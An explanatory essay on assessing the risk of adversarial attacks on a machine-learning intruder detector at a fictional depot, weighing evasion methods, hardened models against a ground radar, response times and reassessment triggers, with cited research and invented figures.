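Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticised security research for studying attackers that no real system was likely to face. They asked researchers to state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first.

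One of their examples is a stop sign. Knocking it over takes no expertise and always works, whereas altering it subtly so that a self-driving car misreads it takes effort and expertise and may not work on the real car. An assessor who considers only the subtle method would therefore overlook the more likely attack.

Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes too small for a person to notice, and found no convincing case. The depot's guard sees only what the detector reports, so an intruder whose clothing suppresses the alert has no reason to look ordinary. The depot's trials should therefore include conspicuous patterns as well as discreet ones.

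An attacker may get past the detector without changing anything, by hoping for one of the model's ordinary errors. Gilmer and colleagues call this a "test set attack". The depot's detector misses 5% of hostile approaches by people who make no attempt to evade it. At four such approaches a month, it would miss about one every five months.

The table compares the opponent's main options. The ratings are judgements about the fictional depot.

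| Option | Cost to the opponent | Knowledge needed | Chance of success | Depot's main reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concealment | Low | General layout of the site | High where the view is poor | Better views and a different kind of sensor |
| Waiting for bad weather | Delay only | A forecast | Medium to high in the worst conditions | More patrols in those conditions |
| Decoys | Low | What causes an alert | Low, unless the guard is overloaded | Grouping of repeated alerts |
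| Computed pattern | Medium | The model or a close relative | Very uncertain | Frequent updates and a different kind of sensor |
| Tampering with data or the model | High, except for an insider | Access to the supplier or the depot's network | High once inside | Access controls and signed files |

The order broadly agrees with the conclusion of Zhang and colleagues that cheaper and more practical methods than computed attacks often exist. Evidence from computer security also supports this conclusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of software that detects network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real intruder had ever computed an evasion attack from a model's gradients. However, networks differ from cameras, and a successful evasion may leave no evidence.

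The rating for computed patterns depends heavily on how much the opponent knows. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) cites experiments in which attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time with imperfect knowledge and 100% of the time with full knowledge. But in RAND's test on small images, secrecy gave very little protection. The depot can't tell which result applies to its own detector without a trial, so the entry is "very uncertain". The cost rating may also fall as AI agents take over more of the specialist's work.

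Tampering no longer looks difficult once the opponent is inside the network. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) concludes that once attackers have access, ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than computed adversarial attacks. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. Raff and colleagues suggest digitally signing each training image together with its label, so that later changes to either can be detected. An attacker would then have to corrupt new images or be hired to label them.

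### Why past frequency is a poor guide

The detector misses 60% of evasive approaches, in which the intruder tries to avoid detection. If *e* is the share of hostile approaches that are evasive, the overall miss rate is:

$$0.05(1-e)+0.60e$$

If a tenth of hostile approaches are evasive, the detector misses 10.5% of all hostile approaches. The depot might estimate the evasive share from its own records, but an estimate based on the alert log would be too low. Out of 1,000 hostile approaches, 100 would be evasive, and the detector would report 40 of these and 855 of the 900 ordinary ones. Only 4.5% of the reported approaches would be evasive, less than half the true share.

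Even an accurate count of past approaches would be a poor forecast of future ones, because opponents can learn which approaches the detector misses. They would then have a strong incentive to use those approaches every time, and the miss rate could rise to 60% even though the detector had not changed.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, explain why methods designed for earthquakes and machine failures work badly when the threat is a person. Unlike an earthquake, a patient attacker waits for favourable conditions. If the depot's detector misses 5% of people on average but 23% in fog, the 23% rate applies to an opponent who comes only in fog.

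Attackers can also investigate before they choose. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker has two plans, one with a 30% chance of success and the other with 60%. Using a conventional analysis, the defender expects the second plan and spends the whole budget on stopping it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether the second plan would work, and has a 40% chance of learning that it would fail and switching to the first. Splitting the budget between the two plans would then save an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for defending only against the second. An opponent who tests patterns on a detector related to the depot's is doing this kind of research.

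A risk ranking can become less accurate if opponents obtain it, because they may avoid the highest-ranked methods, expecting the depot to be ready for them. The depot should therefore restrict who can read its assessment.

There are two ways to handle a likelihood that depends on someone else's decisions. Adversarial risk analysis models the attacker's decisions and treats them as uncertainties for the defender, as described in *A Graphical Adversarial Risk Analysis Model for Oil and Gas Drilling Cybersecurity* (2014). This takes time and requires assumptions about what the attacker wants. A small site can instead use the method Brown and Cox recommend, which fits on one page. The defender sets a range of likelihoods consistent with what they know, then chooses the defence with the smallest expected loss at the worst point in that range.

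### Choosing a defence across the range

The depot is considering two purchases. One is a hardened detector, retrained on attacked images, that misses 8% of ordinary approaches and 40% of evasive ones. The other is a ground radar that misses 30% of both kinds and can raise an alert by itself. If the radar's failures are independent of the camera's, the two together miss 18% of evasive approaches (60% of 30%). The table gives the overall miss rates.

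| Defence (invented figures) | No approaches evasive | A tenth evasive | All evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current detector | 5% | 10.5% | 60% |
| Hardened detector | 8% | 11.2% | 40% |
| Current detector and radar | 1.5% | 3.2% | 18% |

The hardened detector is better than the current one only if more than about 13% of hostile approaches are evasive. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison, in which one hardened model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another was not the best choice at any share of attacks.

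Raff and colleagues give a simpler rule. If *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy and *z* is the accuracy lost through hardening, and all errors cost the same, then the two models are equally good when:

$$z=pA$$

For example, if an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth choosing. For the depot, where hardening lowers accuracy by three percentage points, the rule gives a break-even share of about 3% instead of 13%. The rule favours hardening because it assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the hardened model is as accurate on attacks as on ordinary inputs. The depot's hardened detector misses 40% of evasive approaches, so the rule would be misleading there.

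Raff and colleagues also recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions to set an upper limit on *p*. This method works better for a bank with thousands of frauds than for a depot with four hostile approaches a month.

On these figures, the radar is the better purchase across the whole range, although its false alarms will take up some of the guard's time. The 18% also assumes that the radar and the camera miss approaches independently. If the camera missed every approach that the radar missed, the pair would miss 30% of evasive approaches, still fewer than the hardened detector's 40%.

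### How long a weakness stays open

Zhang and colleagues draw a lesson about speed from the Second World War. Each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar, and the advantage went to the side that more quickly noticed when one of its devices had been defeated, withdrew it and issued a replacement. The problem persists in electronic warfare. RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* reports that current threats require much faster updates than the existing US reprogramming system was designed to deliver.

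At the depot, the expected number of unseen approaches while a weakness is open is:

$$4\times\frac{\text{days open}}{30}\times0.60$$

This example assumes four hostile approaches a month, all of them evasive, and no radar. If it takes 30 days to notice the weakness and 10 to repair it, about 3.2 approaches pass unseen. If noticing and repairing it take 15 days in total, the number falls to 1.2. If one unseen approach in 20 causes $2 million of damage, the expected loss falls from $320,000 to $120,000. If approaches come at random times, the chance that at least one passes unseen is 96% over 40 days and 70% over 15, so even the faster response leaves a serious risk.

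Most of the possible reduction in the number of approaches that pass would come from noticing the weakness sooner. Halving the repair time to 5 days would still leave the weakness open for 35 days, during which 2.8 approaches would pass.

The depot can't notice faster by watching its alerts, because it learns of a missed approach only if a patrol finds a trace, such as a cut fence or footprints. Patrols find traces of 40% of the 2.4 approaches missed each month, or about one a month, which gives the 30 days. If six similar depots used the same detector, faced the same opponent and shared their reports, the first trace at any of them would appear after about five days on average. Sharing reports would cut the total from 40 days to 15 without new equipment.

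The radar would also shorten the wait, since it would detect 70% of the people the camera missed, the first after about 18 days on average. The repair would take another 10 days, and over those 28 days about 0.7 approaches would pass both sensors undetected.

Depot staff can also do the equivalent of taking a defeated system out of use. As soon as they suspect a weakness, they can stop relying on the detector and send out more patrols while the supplier works on a repair. In the 15-day case, if the extra patrols start on the seventh day and catch half of the people the detector misses, the number who pass unseen falls from 1.2 to about 0.8.

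A spare detector would make replacement faster, but it can be weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested dividing the training data among three models and keeping two in reserve in case an opponent stole the first. Under a black-box attack, each of the three was 10% to 12% accurate, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. They advise keeping such spares only where theft of the model is likely.

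They also argue that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining against a known example is easy. This is too optimistic for computed patterns, since retraining gave only partial protection in the *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches* experiments. New procedures take longer to introduce than new software. The same RAND report allows weeks for training staff, so the depot should train its guards in the fallback procedure before they need it.

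### Grading evidence and recording assumptions

An assessor should grade separately whether anyone has used a method and how reliable the estimate of its success rate is. MITRE's maturity grades help with the first. For the second, the best evidence is a trial at the site with its own sensors and suitable controls. An outdoor trial elsewhere ranks second, a digital experiment third and expert judgement last. A method can rank high on one scale and low on the other. Armies have used decoys for centuries, for example, but nobody has published how often decoys fool a detector like the depot's.

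The depot's record of its assumptions might look like this.

| Assumption (all invented) | Value used | Basis | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approaches the detector misses | 5% | 10 misses in 200 staff trials at the depot | 2–9% |
| Evasive approaches the detector misses | 60% | 12 misses in 20 staff trials at the depot | 36–81% |
| Evasive approaches the radar misses | 30% | Supplier's trials at another site | Unknown |
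| Hostile approaches a month | 4 | Alerts and traces | 2–8 |
| Missed approaches of which patrols find a trace | 40% | Guards' judgement | 20–60% |

The first two ranges are 95% confidence intervals that assume independent trials, and the last two are judgements. Each row should also include a date and the name of the person responsible for checking it.

The record becomes more useful when the assessor varies each value to see whether the decision changes. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) includes this kind of sensitivity analysis, which tests whether the best set of defences stays the best when the assumptions change.

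If patrols find traces of 40% of missed approaches, an average of 2.5 people get past the detector by the time the patrols find the first trace. Another 0.8 follow during the 10-day repair, for a total of 3.3. The earlier figure of 3.2 rounds the time to notice down to 30 days. Raising the detector's miss rate for evasive approaches from 36% to 81% increases the total only from about 3.0 to 3.6, because patrols also have more traces to find when the detector misses more people. The total rises from 2.5 to 5.8 if the share of missed approaches that patrols find traces of falls from 60% to 20%.

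The guards' guess therefore matters more than the detector's exact miss rate. The depot could check the guess cheaply by having staff leave marks along the fence at recorded times and counting how many the patrols report.

The choice between the radar and the hardened detector is less sensitive and could change only if the radar missed more than 40% of evasive approaches. The 30% figure comes from another site, so the depot should test it before buying. Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it can't change a decision, so a more precise estimate of how independently the two sensors fail can wait.

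### Which tasks may depend on the detector alone

A task can depend on the detector alone if the worst plausible miss rate is tolerable and someone would soon discover a miss by other means. For the depot, the worst plausible miss rate is at least 60%, even if the average is low.

Counting the delivery trucks at the gate passes this test because the delivery notes show any error the same day and a missed truck does no damage. Watching the fence beside the fuel tanks fails because, if all approaches are evasive, the detector misses 2.4 people a month there, and the depot may not find out about a missed person until there is a fire. This task needs the radar or a guard who watches the raw video.

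Some tasks depend on the detector in ways that are easy to miss. A manager who cancels a patrol because the night has been quiet is treating the lack of alerts as evidence that nobody is there. Software that dims the lights or switches off a second camera until the detector raises an alert relies on the same assumption. The assessor should therefore list every decision that staff or software make when there is no alert, and apply the same test to each.

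### When to reassess

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that existing frameworks for cyber risk were designed for human-driven threats with relatively stable characteristics and can't model rapid changes in capability. An annual review can't keep up with such changes either, so the depot also needs a list of events that trigger a new assessment immediately.

Some of the events that should trigger a reassessment are changes at the depot, such as a new detector version, a moved camera, a long radar outage or a new task for the detector. Others change what the opponent knows or can do. If someone steals a camera with the detector inside, the opponent can study the model at leisure, and computed patterns become a more practical option. Raff and colleagues likewise reserve hardened models mainly for cases where attackers have stolen the data or can take the product apart. Zhang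 and colleagues advise keeping a list of published attacks with the information and equipment that each one requires. A new attack on that list should also trigger a reassessment if the depot's opponent already has everything it requires.

The most important trigger is a trace without an alert. If all approaches were ordinary, the detector would miss one about every five months, and patrols would find a trace of two in five of those. Investigating every unexplained trace would therefore mean about one investigation a year even if nothing had changed. Waiting for a second trace would avoid most of these investigations, but if opponents had found a weakness, the average time to notice it would double from one month to two. Each month of delay adds about $240,000 in expected damage, which is likely to be more than even a thorough investigation would cost.

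For each trigger, the depot should name a person who can order extra patrols the same night, without waiting for the new assessment.
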